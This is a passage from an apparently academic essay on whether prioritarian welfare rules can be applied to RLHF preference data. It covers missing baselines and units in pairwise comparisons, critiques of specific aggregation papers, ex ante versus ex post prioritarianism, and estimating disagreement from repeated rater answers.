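Choosing a different concave function cannot solve this problem. Suppose one response leaves Ann's well-being at 80 and Bob's at 20, and a second leaves them at 70 and 30. The strict Pigou–Dalton principle ranks the second response higher because it moves 10 units from the better-off person to the worse-off one. If we subtract 60 from both of Ann's numbers and add 60 to both of Bob's, the second response instead lowers Ann from 20 to 10 and raises Bob from 80 to 90. Each person prefers the same response as before, so a rule that uses only comparison data must still rank the second response higher. But the transfer now goes from the worse-off person to the better-off one, so Pigou–Dalton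 requires the opposite ranking. Therefore no rule based only on comparisons can satisfy the principle, however many comparisons developers collect.

### Park and colleagues' exponential rule

Some researchers have nevertheless applied concave rules to scores learned from comparisons. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, first estimate a separate reward function for each rater. They then combine the rewards r₁, …, rₙ that a response earns:

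Agg(r) = (1/α) · log((e^(α·r₁) + … + e^(α·rₙ)) / n)

The rule is the plain average when α = 0. The result approaches the lowest reward as α falls towards minus infinity and the highest as α rises towards infinity. When α is negative, the rule ranks responses as the Kolm–Pollak rule does with k = −α.

Park and colleagues justify the rule with six axioms. Five are the Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity and Pigou–Dalton conditions under slightly different names. The sixth, translation independence, requires that adding a constant to everyone's reward leave the ranking unchanged. This axiom leads to an exponential function. Since e^(α(r + c)) equals e^(αc) · e^(αr), adding c to every reward multiplies the whole sum by e^(αc) and so preserves the ranking.

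The paper presents all values of α as satisfying the six axioms, but the Pigou–Dalton principle holds only when α is negative. A lossless transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves the combined score unchanged when α = 0 and lowers it when α is positive. With α = 0.05, for example, two people at 80 and 20 get a combined score of 67.1, which falls to 58.7 if 10 units move from the first to the second.

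The paper's translation independence axiom allows the added constant to differ from rater to rater. The exponential rule fails this version unless α = 0, and the example of Ann and Bob shows that no rule can satisfy both this version and Pigou–Dalton. With negative α, the rule's ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when everyone's reward shifts by the same amount, as the ten-person case with α = −0.05 illustrates.

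| Levels under B | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 80, two at 20 | 43.7 | 48.6 | B |
| Eight at 110, two at 50 | 73.7 | 78.6 | B |
| All ten at 50 | 50.1 | 50.0 | A |

All three rows produce the same comparison data. For any α between about −0.07 and −0.0045, the rule selects B when the true levels are used and A when baselines are set equal.

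Park and colleagues' model has the same problem, even though it has no separate constant for each rater. Rater i's reward is the product of a personal vector θᵢ and a list of features that describes the response, so a response whose features are all zero would score zero for everyone. That shared zero is arbitrary, because the features come from the internal workings of a neural network, where zero has no special meaning. If a developer adds a fixed vector v to every response's features, the comparisons stay the same, but rater i's rewards all shift by v · θᵢ, which is different for raters with different preferences.

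The same paper proposes asking raters for probabilities instead of single choices, such as 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. A pooling formula then combines these probabilities directly, and a theorem links the formula to the exponential rule. The theorem assumes that all raters have the same lower bound on their rewards, and the proof uses this bound to assign them all the same constant.

That is a strong assumption about levels. In the ten-person case, suppose the scores equal well-being and the raters report their Bradley–Terry probabilities accurately. With α = −0.05, pooling the opinions gives A a 57 per cent share, but combining the true levels and converting the result back into a probability gives A less than 1 per cent.

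Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, estimate a reward function for each party, which can be a person or a group, and then maximise the average, the Nash product or the lowest value across parties. They add the same constant C₀ to every party's rewards to keep them positive. They note that C₀ cancels from every comparison but that different choices of C₀ may lead to different policies, so their guarantees hold only for the constant they fixed.

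The larger C₀ is, the less priority the Nash product gives to the worse off. When C₀ is much larger than the differences between people, the logarithm is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so the Nash product ranks options almost as the sum does. In the ten-person case, the product ranks B above A with the true levels, but A above B if the developer adds 200 to everybody's level. A developer could therefore announce a prioritarian rule and get utilitarian results through a choice of C₀ that looks like a technical detail.

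Zhong and colleagues also give an example with three responses. Half the population assigns them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns 0, ½ and 1. The responses tie when the comparisons are pooled, but the Nash product and maximin both select the middle one, which gives each half ½. This is a good reason to record who gave which answer. But the compromise depends on both halves having the same baseline. If the first half's rewards were 2, 1½ and 1, their comparisons would be the same, but both rules would select the third response, which is best for the second half.

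### Reliable choices can look like high stakes

The utilitarian sum does not need these constants, but it does need a common unit. Suppose a rater's choices follow

P(A preferred to B) = σ((w(A) − w(B)) / s)

where w is well-being and s measures how noisy the rater's choices are. Two raters each gain 2 from A. The one with s = 1 picks A 88 per cent of the time, and the one with s = 4 picks it 62 per cent of the time. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to each rater estimates score differences of 2 and 0.5, and could conclude that the first has four times as much at stake.

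Raters may give noisy answers because they are tired, unfamiliar with the subject, or reading in a second language, but none of this makes the outcome matter less to them.

The error can reverse a utilitarian verdict. If the two people in the ten-person case lose 10 each, their total loss of 20 exceeds the other eight's total gain of 16, so the sum favours B. But if the eight have s = 1 and the two have s = 4, the total gain in the fitted scores is still 16 while the total loss is only 5, so the sum favours A. If the eight still have s = 1, A comes out ahead whenever the two people's s is above 1.25.

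*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* makes no assumptions about how different users' utilities are related, but averaging those utilities treats a difference of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale as equally important for every user. This may be a reasonable approximation among similar raters doing the same task, but the comparisons cannot confirm it.

The amount of noise can also vary among a single rater's choices. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that the Bradley–Terry model gives equal importance to any two improvements a rater chooses equally often. A rater might pick the better response 95 per cent of the time both when it corrects a spelling mistake and when it corrects a dangerous dose of medicine. In the paper's experiments, the model poorly predicted the values raters gave when asked directly. If that result is typical, even comparisons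 within one person's scores are unreliable.

The missing unit is a smaller problem than the missing constant if raters are similarly noisy. If the noisiest rater's s is at most 1.5 times the least noisy rater's, the sum of fitted scores gives the correct utilitarian verdict whenever total gains and total losses differ by a factor of more than 1.5. If the two people lose 19 each, the factor is about 2.4, so the verdict would be correct. A prioritarian has no comparable guarantee, because the missing constants can take any value without affecting how consistently people choose.

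### Putting everyone's scores on one scale

Developers can choose the constants and units by convention. One common proposal is to score each person's worst response 0 and their best 1. This assumes that everyone gains the same amount from getting their favourite response instead of their least favourite. When there are only two responses, adding up the scores gives the same result as a majority vote, so in the ten-person case A scores 8 and B scores 2.

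With more responses, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, the basic case could also include a response C that puts the eight people at 60 and the two at 20, which is worse than B for the eight and no better for the two. The eight people's scores then run from 60 to 82, so their gain of 2 from A is only 0.09 of their range, while the two people's loss of 6 is still the whole of theirs. The total is now 8 for A and 9.27 for B, so adding C changes the winner from A to B. This violates Arrow's requirement that the choice between A and B depend only on how people compare those two.

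One philosophical argument for this scaling is that well-being consists in getting what one wants, so two people who each get their favourite response are equally well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that expensive tastes and adaptive preferences are problems for this approach. Someone who has learned to expect little may get their favourite response and still be badly off. The scale would give that person the highest score, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to help the worse off.

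Another fix is to subtract each person's lowest score and then multiply the results across people. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which Park and colleagues mention as a way to keep the Nash product from depending on constants added to people's scores. It also doesn't require a common unit. But it measures only how far each person is above their own worst response, so someone at 14 and someone at 80 can both count as having zero.

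In the basic case, suppose the model gives A with probability p. On average, the eight people are 2p above their worst level and the other two are 6(1 − p) above theirs. The product is

(2p)⁸ × (6(1 − p))²

which is largest at p = 0.8. The 2 and the 6 only multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best value of p. Replacing the 6 with 19 would still give A 80 per cent of the time. With two responses, the rule simply reproduces the vote shares. It protects a minority better than always giving the majority's choice, but it does not give extra weight to people who are badly off or have a lot to lose.

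A third convention fixes the length of each person's preference vector. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six objectives, such as years of life gained and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Their algorithm estimated the weight each person gave each objective after an average of about 40 questions per person.

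Comparisons determine only the ratios between these weights, since doubling all six would not change any answer. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scaled each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averaged them. They acknowledge that aggregation requires a common normalisation and mention the alternative of making the weights themselves add up to 1.

People with broad concerns have more influence if each person's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1 than if the weights themselves do. Someone who cares about only one objective has a weight of 1 on it either way. Someone who cares equally about all six has a weight of 0.41 on each under the first convention and 0.17 under the second, and so has about 2.4 times as much influence under the first. Nothing in the participants' answers is a reason to prefer either convention.

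Developers also standardise reward scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that this makes two reward functions identical if they differ only by an added constant and a positive scaling factor. Standardising is a sensible way to put models on a similar numerical scale. But if a developer applied it to each rater separately, every rater's scores would have the same mean and spread, and any real information they contained about levels or stakes would be lost.

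### Asking for more than comparisons

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* recommends asking raters for numerical values. A shared rating scale seems to provide both levels and units, since one person's 4 is higher than another's 2. This works only if people use the scale in the same way.

The evidence suggests that comparison data often don't contain levels and units of well-being. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting expert judgements of aesthetic quality. When annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10 per cent of the time, while another did so 81 per cent of the time. Annotators also agreed more closely with the group's ranking when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

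Labels for the strength of a preference have the same weakness. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators compared AI-generated videos and marked their confidence with one of three labels. One annotator chose "Clearly better" 61 per cent of the time and "Slightly better" 34 per cent. The annotators' use of the labels varied substantially, independently of which video they preferred. A developer who converted the labels into stakes would give extra influence to annotators who tend to choose strong labels.

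Developers could correct for these habits by rescaling every annotator's scores to the same average and spread. But if an annotator gives lower scores because they are worse off, rescaling removes the information about well-being that a prioritarian rule needs. To tell whether low scores reflect habit or lower well-being, developers need some cases in which they already know people are equally well off.

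Another approach uses extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a person, including that person's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi used them to give his impartial observer a way to compare lives, and Adler has developed the idea for prioritarian rules. In the ten-person case, a judge might prefer being one of the eight under A to being one of the two under B, which is a comparison of levels.

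Gambles can provide the units. The judge chooses between A and B, knowing they have an even chance of being one of the eight or one of the two. If they choose B, the loss to one of the two under A counts for more than the gain to one of the eight. A rule that also needs a zero point requires a further judgement, such as which life is only just worth living.

This method can in principle supply everything a concave rule needs, but its results depend on the judge. A person who has never been poor or seriously ill may misjudge what such a life is like. Harsanyi expected well-informed judges to agree, because he thought the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. That seems optimistic, since two people can know all the facts about a quiet life and an adventurous one and still disagree about which is better. The units also reflect the judge's attitude to risk, so the objection that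 Sen and Weymark raised against Harsanyi applies here too.

A developer could instead measure levels of well-being directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do and be, may allow comparisons that are easier to test and less morally troubling. The developer would then have to decide which resources or abilities matter and how to weigh them, even for people who would weigh them differently.

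Developers could combine such measurements with comparisons. If a developer knows a person's levels of well-being under two responses, and the person prefers one response to the other, the two levels determine the missing constant and unit. For example, suppose one of the two people is at 20 under B and 14 under A, and their fitted score for B is 1.5 points higher than for A. One point then corresponds to 4 units of well-being. If the same person's fitted score for a new response is 0.5 points higher than for B, their estimated level under it is 22.

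## Whether priority applies to a response, a policy or a whole life

The levels in that calculation could describe how well a person's whole life goes, or only how well the model's answers suit them. Prioritarians usually mean the whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition applies the concave function to lifetime well-being. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, use a scale on which 0 is a life no better or worse for the person than never existing, and 100 is an uncommonly good life. Training methods instead apply the function to reward scores, which estimate how much a person likes particular responses.

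### Satisfied users with bad lives

Suppose Ingrid is rich and healthy, with a lifetime well-being of 90, while Joel's is 20. Ingrid dislikes the model's chatty style and gives its response a score of 2, but Joel gives it an 8. A terser response would raise Ingrid's score by 1 and lower Joel's by 1. A developer who adds up the square roots of the scores would favor the terser response, because Ingrid gains 0.32 and Joel loses 0.18. But suppose the developer adds up the square roots of lifetime well-being instead, and each point of score is worth 0.01 units of well-being to either rater. The developer would then favor the chatty response, because Joel's loss counts about 2.1 times as much as Ingrid's gain.

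Applying priority to raters' scores helps whoever is least satisfied with the model's outputs. That may be a reasonable standard of service, but it isn't supported by the argument that benefits matter more when they go to people whose lives are going badly.

Applying the concave function to one response at a time can also make everyone worse off. Suppose a model will answer two prompts that matter to both Ann and Bob. Under an uneven policy, Ann gets 9 and Bob gets 1 on the first prompt, and they swap on the second. Under an even policy, each gets 4.5 on both prompts. For each prompt, the sum of square roots is 4 under the uneven policy and 4.24 under the even one, so a developer who judges each response separately picks the even policy. But Ann and Bob each get a total of 9 under that policy, and they would each have gotten 10 under the uneven one.

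### Small stakes turn the rule into a weighted sum

A single answer rarely makes much difference to a whole life. Let wᵢ be person i's lifetime level if the model gives response B, and let dᵢ be the small change in that level if it gives A instead. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so

g(wᵢ + dᵢ) ≈ g(wᵢ) + g′(wᵢ) · dᵢ

where g′(wᵢ) is the slope of g at the person's current level. Adding this up over everyone and subtracting the value of B gives A's advantage:

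g′(w₁) · d₁ + g′(w₂) · d₂ + … + g′(wₙ) · dₙ

This is the utilitarian sum of stakes with a weight on each person. The weight depends on how well that person's life is going, not on how much they like either response.

The slope of the square root is 1/(2√w), which is 0.056 at level 80 and 0.112 at level 20. In the basic ten-person case, the eight people's gains come to 8 × 2 × 0.056, or about 0.89. The two people's losses come to 2 × 6 × 0.112, or about 1.34, so B wins. Calculated from the square roots themselves instead of their slopes, the figures are 0.89 and 1.46.

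The approximation gets worse as the loss grows, because the curve becomes steeper on the way down.

| Loss to each of the two people at level 20 | Combined loss by the weighted sum | Exact combined loss in square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 6.94 |

For a loss of 0.01 at level 20, the error is only about one part in 8,000. Even with larger stakes, the weighted sum usually picks the same response. In the ten-person case, it picks the wrong response only when the two people lose between about 3.8 and 4 units each.

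Small losses can add up, though. In the earlier series of 33 changes, each change raised the eight people by 0.2 and lowered the two by 0.6, and an Atkinson rule with γ = 0.15 blocked the fourteenth. If the developer calculates the weights only once, at the start, each change brings gains of 1.6 and weighted losses of about 1.48, so all 33 pass and the two people end up near zero. The developer has to recalculate the weights as people's lives change, or judge the whole policy by its total effect on each person.

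### What a developer would have to know

Applying priority to whole lives avoids one problem with comparison data, which is that each rater's scores contain an unknown constant. The weighted sum uses only differences between a rater's scores, so the constant cancels. The developer still needs stakes in a common unit, and now also needs outside information about how well each rater's life is going.

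Rough answers may be enough. In the ten-person case, the total gain is 16 and the total loss is 12, so B wins by the weighted sum if a unit counts at least a third more for the two people than for the eight. With the square root, it does whenever the two are below level 45 and the eight are at 80. A developer who estimates the two people's level at 30 when it is 20 still correctly picks B.

Giving worse-off raters extra votes is not a substitute. If the two people's votes counted double, A would still win by 8 to 4, because votes don't reflect that the two people have three times as much at stake.

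### A coin flip or a compromise

A trained policy can give different responses to the same prompt, so a developer also has to decide how a concave rule should handle chance. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about which response is best. Each group scores 1 under its favourite and 0 under the other group's favourite, while a compromise response gives both groups 0.4. Assume for now that the groups have no well-being beyond these scores.

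The model could give the compromise every time or flip a coin between the two favourites. The coin flip gives each group an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the compromise. A developer who applies the square root to the expected scores prefers the coin flip, since √0.5 is 0.71 and √0.4 is 0.63. A developer who applies it to the actual outcomes prefers the compromise, because the coin flip always leaves one group with 1 and the other with 0, so the average square root is 0.50, compared with 0.63 for the compromise.

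These are the ex ante and ex post versions of prioritarianism:

- Ex ante: find each person's expected well-being, apply g to it, then add across people.
- Ex post: apply g to each person's well-being in every possible outcome, add across people, then take the expected value of that sum.

Utilitarians don't have to choose between the ex ante and ex post versions, because averaging over outcomes and adding across people give the same result in either order. When g is concave, a gamble's ex post value is lower than its ex ante value. If g is the square root, the two versions disagree here whenever the compromise is worth between 0.25 and 0.5.

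Repetition reduces the disagreement if the developer applies g to each person's total. A person who asks a hundred such questions gets about 50 points if a separate coin flip decides each answer, or 40 from the compromise. The ex post value of the flips is then about 7.06 per person, against 6.32 for the compromise, so both versions favour the flips. The conflict is more serious when a person's wins and losses can't average out, as with one grave medical question, or when a single decision in training fixes the answer for everyone.

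### Better prospects for everyone

The ex post version can choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects. Both groups expect 0.5 from the coin flip and 0.4 from the compromise, so choosing the compromise violates the ex ante Pareto principle, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

The ex ante version has a different problem, which is that its ranking reverses once the coin lands. The developer flips the coin because the rule ranks the flip above the compromise, by 0.71 to 0.63. After the flip, nothing is uncertain, and the same rule ranks the compromise above the result, by 0.63 to 0.50. The developer could have predicted this reversal, because it happens whichever way the coin lands. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued against the ex ante Pareto principle on the ground that people should decide as they would with full information.

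Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002) that prioritarians should give up the ex ante Pareto principle. He holds that the extra weight on the worse off belongs to moral evaluation, not prudence, so a gamble can be better for each person and still be morally worse. Adler also favours this ex post version of prioritarianism.

Parfit defends the same position in *Another Defence of the Priority View* with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at level 10 and the other at level 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse-off man. A helper can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Helping the worse-off man gives each an expected level of 50, while helping the better-off man gives each 50.5. Parfit would still help the worse-off man, because not knowing who he is makes no moral difference. This is a good reply to the objection about prospects.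 Developers often know that a response will hurt some users without knowing which ones, and their ignorance doesn't make the harm less serious.

Parfit's reply is less convincing when the choice affects only one person, or when everyone does well or badly together. In these cases he relies partly on caution, arguing that people should not take every risk for someone else that the person could reasonably take for themselves. He adds that if the person can state a preference, others should normally respect it. A developer could therefore ask users whether they prefer the coin flip or the compromise.

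Prioritarians could keep the ex ante Pareto principle if everyone were as cautious about gambles as Ann in Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi. As Adler and Holtug explain in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), the theorem's other premises then lead to a prioritarian rule. In the coin-flip case with the square root, the compromise would be better for both groups, so the conflict would disappear. But the priority would come from a view about how cautious people should be with their own lives. Someone who thinks cautious and bold people can both be reasonable has little reason to accept a single degree of caution for everybody.

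Ord (2015) argues in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* that prioritarianism sometimes recommends acts that increase inequality, lower total well-being and worsen everyone's prospects. A simple example shows the problem for the ex post version. The first option gives two people an equal chance of both being at 0 or both being at 100. The second puts one person at 36 and the other at 49, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. The second option introduces inequality and lowers each person's expected level from 50 to 42.5, but it raises the average square root from 5 to 6.5, so the ex post version prefers it. A prioritarian can answer that the second option removes a 50% chance that both people end up at 0. This is a serious reply, but anyone who would choose the first option for their own sake will find the result strange.

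### Fair chances and shared fates

The ex post version also gives no value to a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this as an objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, but the possible outcomes are equally good either way.

Parfit agrees that chances matter. In his example, Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless a doctor cures one of them, who will then live to 80. Curing Jack gives them life expectancies of 80 and 40, while a coin toss gives each 60. The ex post version of prioritarianism ranks the two options equally. If years of life stand for well-being, an ex ante version that adds the square roots of their life expectancies ranks the toss higher, by 15.49 to 15.27. Parfit's mixed view, which applies priority to both outcomes and prospects, also ranks the toss higher.

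Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that the mixed view improves on either version alone, but think it overlooks conflicts between people. They describe a parent with two children, each of whom has an even chance of becoming disabled. A disabled child would have a well-being of 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb, and a healthy child 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb. Each child's expected well-being is therefore 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb.

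Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city if exactly one child will become disabled, because in the suburb the better-off child would gain at the other's expense. They would choose the suburb if the children will either both be disabled or both be healthy, because the children's interests then never conflict. All three prioritarian rules treat the two situations alike, since each child's chances are the same in both.

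A method from Fleurbaey can tell them apart. It gives each outcome an equally distributed equivalent, the level which, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. Otsuka and Voorhoeve suppose that 70 and 30 are as good as 45 each, and that 60 and 39 are as good as 47 each. The parent then takes the expected value of these equivalents:

| Option | Exactly one child disabled | Both disabled or both healthy |
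|---|---|---|
| City | 47 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 45 | 50 |

This method follows people's expected well-being when there is no inequality and protects the worse off when there is. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also count inequality in people's prospects, because an unequal outcome is less unfair if the loser had a chance of winning.

Fleurbaey's method gives up separability once chance is involved, so people whom neither option affects can change the verdict, and the developer needs to know their levels. Parfit considers a version of his case in which Tom and Ted are both at 10 or both at 80, while most other people are at 50. Helping them if they are at 10 brings them closer to everyone else, so an egalitarian has a reason to help them in that case, even though Tom and Ted are always equal to each other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve reach their verdict about the shared fate by setting everyone else aside,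 but a developer can't easily do so, because a model's users always live among other people.

### The order that training methods use

Park and colleagues use the ex post order, combining the raters' scores for each response, or each whole conversation, and then averaging the result over what the policy might do. Because the objective is an average over responses, mixing responses can never beat the best single one. In the coin-flip case, their rule gives the compromise when the parameter α is below about −0.82. Otherwise one group's favourite scores at least as well.

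They present two forms of their rule, one with a logarithm and one without, as leading to the same best policy. This is true when the policy gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. But the two forms can have different best policies when chance affects how a conversation develops, which their framework allows. The table applies both forms with α = −1.

| Option | Form with the logarithm | Form without it |
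|---|---|---|
| Compromise: both groups get 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.330 |
| One group gets 1 and the other gets 0 | 0.38 | 0.316 |
| Equal chances that both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.50 | 0.316 |

The form without the logarithm is ex post prioritarian and favours the compromise over both alternatives. The form with the logarithm is Fleurbaey's method, because it converts each set of scores into an equally distributed equivalent before averaging. It favours the gamble in which the groups get the same outcome. Choosing whether to take the logarithm therefore means choosing between two moral views, even though the step looks like a mathematical detail.

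Zhong and colleagues use the ex ante order. They calculate each party's expected reward over all prompts and responses, then apply the Nash product or the minimum. Good treatment on common prompts can therefore make up for bad treatment on a rare one, even if the rare prompt is about something grave.

The ex ante order also weakens their example of the middle response that gives both halves of the population ½. A coin flip between the two halves' favourite responses also gives everyone an expected ½, so it is just as good by their own measure. If the middle response gave everyone 0.49, the coin flip would be better.

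Their main analysis rules out coin flips by allowing only policies that always give the same response to the same prompt, but this doesn't fully protect the compromise. If two such prompts are equally common, the policy can give half the people their favourite response on the first prompt and the other half theirs on the second, so everyone's average is again ½.

### Chance matters less when the levels are lifetimes

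Neither method applies the concave function to people's whole lives. If they did, the disagreement about the coin flip would usually disappear. Suppose both groups are at lifetime level 50 and the scores add small amounts to it. The coin flip raises the square root by 0.0353 per person on the ex ante version and by 0.0352 on the ex post version. The compromise raises it by 0.0282, so the flip ranks higher on both versions.

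When stakes are small, the priority function g is nearly straight over the range of possible outcomes, so it hardly matters whether the developer averages before or after applying it. The order matters when a response can change most of a life. For example, each group might end up at 80 under its own favourite response and at 10 under the other group's, while a compromise would put both at 38. If g is a square root, the ex post version chooses the compromise and the ex ante version chooses a coin flip between the two favourites.

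If one group's lives are going better than the other's, a prioritarian may prefer always giving the worse-off group its favourite response to either the coin flip or the compromise. Suppose one group is at level 80, the other is at 20, and each still gains 1 unit from its favourite. For each pair of people, one from each group, always giving the worse-off group's favourite adds about 0.11 to the sum of the square roots of their levels, compared with about 0.08 for the coin flip and 0.07 for the compromise. A prioritarian who applies priority to whole lives would therefore have the model give the worse-off group's favourite whenever the two groups' stakes are equal, until the groups were equally well off.

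## What can be recovered when each rater gives few answers

Those comparisons assumed that the two groups' well-being was known. Developers usually have to estimate it from a few answers per rater, and often can't tell which answers came from the same person. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* notes.

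Having few answers from each rater limits what a developer can learn, even if the missing baselines and units are already settled. To settle them here, suppose that all raters choose with the same amount of noise and are equally well off when the model declines to answer.

### Even votes can hide a divided population

In the earlier example from Halpern and colleagues, response A gives everyone 2 units of well-being, while B gives 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the average square root is 1.41 under A and 1.37 under B.

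Half the raters gain 1 unit from response B relative to the other response, and half lose 1. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first half pick B 73 per cent of the time and the second half 27 per cent, so a vote between the two responses is even. The vote would also be even if both responses gave everyone 2 units and people chose at random.

| What A gives | What B gives | Votes for A | Raters who would answer the same way twice | Sum of square roots favours |
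|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to everyone | 2 to everyone | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 2 to everyone | 3 to half, 1 to half | 50% | 61% | A |
| 3 to half, 1 to half | 2 to everyone | 50% | 61% | B |

If each rater answers only once, adding more raters won't help the developer distinguish these cases. Asking the same raters twice shows whether people are divided, because raters with a real preference tend to repeat it. But it doesn't show whether A or B is the uneven response, because in both cases half the people prefer A by 1 unit and half prefer B by 1 unit.

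The developer can tell the uneven response from the even one by asking raters to compare each with a refusal. If a refusal leaves everyone at 2, raters give the same answer twice 61 per cent of the time for the uneven response and 50 per cent of the time for the even one.

### Why a concave rule needs the variance

Let m be the average well-being under a response and u the well-being of a random person. If g is smooth and people are not too far from the average, then

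average of g(u) ≈ g(m) + ½ · g″(m) · Var(u)

Here Var(u), the variance, is the average squared difference from m, and g″(m) measures how sharply g bends at m. The differences average to zero, so they have no term of their own. For a utilitarian, g is a straight line, so g″ is zero and the variance has no effect. For a strictly concave g, g″ is typically negative, and a response loses value as people's outcomes spread out.

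Under the uneven response, m is 2 and the variance is 1. The square root has g″(2) = −0.088, so the formula gives 1.370, close to the exact 1.366. If the response gave 4 to half the people and 0 to the rest, the formula would give 1.24, but the exact figure would be 1. With gaps that wide, a prioritarian needs to know more about the distribution than its mean and variance.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that without information about the raters, no M-estimator can reliably estimate even the variance of people's stakes, however many comparisons it uses. M-estimators are a broad class of methods that choose parameters by minimising a loss summed over the comparisons, and they include ordinary reward-model fitting and DPO.

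The theorem does not settle whether another kind of method could do better. But in the case of A and B, the votes are identical whether the variance of stakes is 0 or 1, so no method could recover the variance from those votes.

### Two answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of answers from the same rater is enough for an approximate estimate. Let p be the share of raters who choose B, q the chance that one rater would choose B twice, and d the average stake. Then

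variance of stakes ≈ (q − p²) / σ′(d)²

where σ′(d) is the slope of the logistic curve at d. In the divided population, p is 0.5, q is 0.303 and the slope is ¼. The estimate is 0.85, and the true variance is 1. Developers don't have to repeat any question literally. They can train a model on pairs of different questions that the same people answered, and use it to predict what would happen if someone answered one question twice.

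The estimate is too low when stakes are large. With an even vote, q can't exceed 0.5, so the formula never gives a variance above 4. If half the people gain 10 and the others lose 10, the true variance is 100 and the estimate is about 4. Shirali and colleagues designed the estimate to bring DPO closer to maximising average reward. If a prioritarian used it to measure inequality, the errors would be largest in the most unequal cases, which matter most to prioritarians.

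A third possible explanation for an even vote is that raters had no preference but the interface forced them to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much can be learned about each explanation from anonymous votes. They measure lasting disagreement as the variance between people in how they tend to answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that raters with no preference choose at random. A 60–40 vote is then compatible both with no lasting disagreement and with a level of 0.96, in which everyone has a fixed opinion. As many as 80 per cent of raters could have had no preference.

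Asking each rater the same question more than once settles part of this. Lasting disagreement is twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater gives conflicting answers. For A and B, these rates are 50 per cent and 39 per cent, so lasting disagreement is about 0.21. A "no preference" button can show how many raters had no preference, which repeated questions can't.

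Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with matching votes but different causes of disagreement. A developer with only anonymous votes did little better than chance at telling the causes apart, and only repeats and abstentions together identified every cause reliably. Their formal guarantee requires far more data than the simulations did. About 61,000 anonymous answers and 15,000 repeated pairs are enough to classify one question with 95 per cent confidence when its values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, but no developer could collect that much data for every prompt.

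The method also requires a rater's second answer to be independent of the first, given their preference. A rater who remembers choosing B at random, and chooses it again to seem consistent, looks like someone with a firm opinion. Lasting disagreement describes choices and doesn't measure well-being, so it is close to 1 whether half the people lose 5 units or 50.

### Keeping a record of which group answered

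Recording which group each rater belongs to can also help. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the middle of three responses gives everyone ½, while the first and last each give 1 to one half of the population and 0 to the other. The middle response has a variance of zero and an average square root of 0.71, compared with ¼ and 0.50 for each of the others.

The pooled votes tie, so chance variation in the sample could lead the developer to select a response that gives half the people nothing. With group labels, the developer can see that the half who favour the first response prefer it to the middle one 62 per cent of the time and to the last one 73 per cent of the time. The developer can recover the group's reward differences from those figures.

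Zhong and colleagues turn this into a general method for "parties", which may be people or groups. They assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, plus the constant that cannot be estimated from comparisons. They also assume that every party's weights combine the same few underlying patterns, so one party's answers help to estimate another's rewards.

The developer first fits all the parties' rewards together and works out a range of plausible values for each. The developer then calculates the welfare each policy would produce under the least favourable plausible rewards, and chooses the policy with the highest figure. This prevents the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

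With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

C* · √((r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here M is the number of parties, n the number of comparisons from each, d the number of features and r the number of shared patterns. C* is large when the comparisons poorly cover the responses the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons per party halves the bound. Zhong and colleagues prove the same rate for the average, the Nash product and the minimum. So once a developer has party labels and has fixed the constant, concave rules need about as much data as the utilitarian rule.

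In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did. Pooled reward models remained substantially below it however much data they had, even when every party had equal weight.

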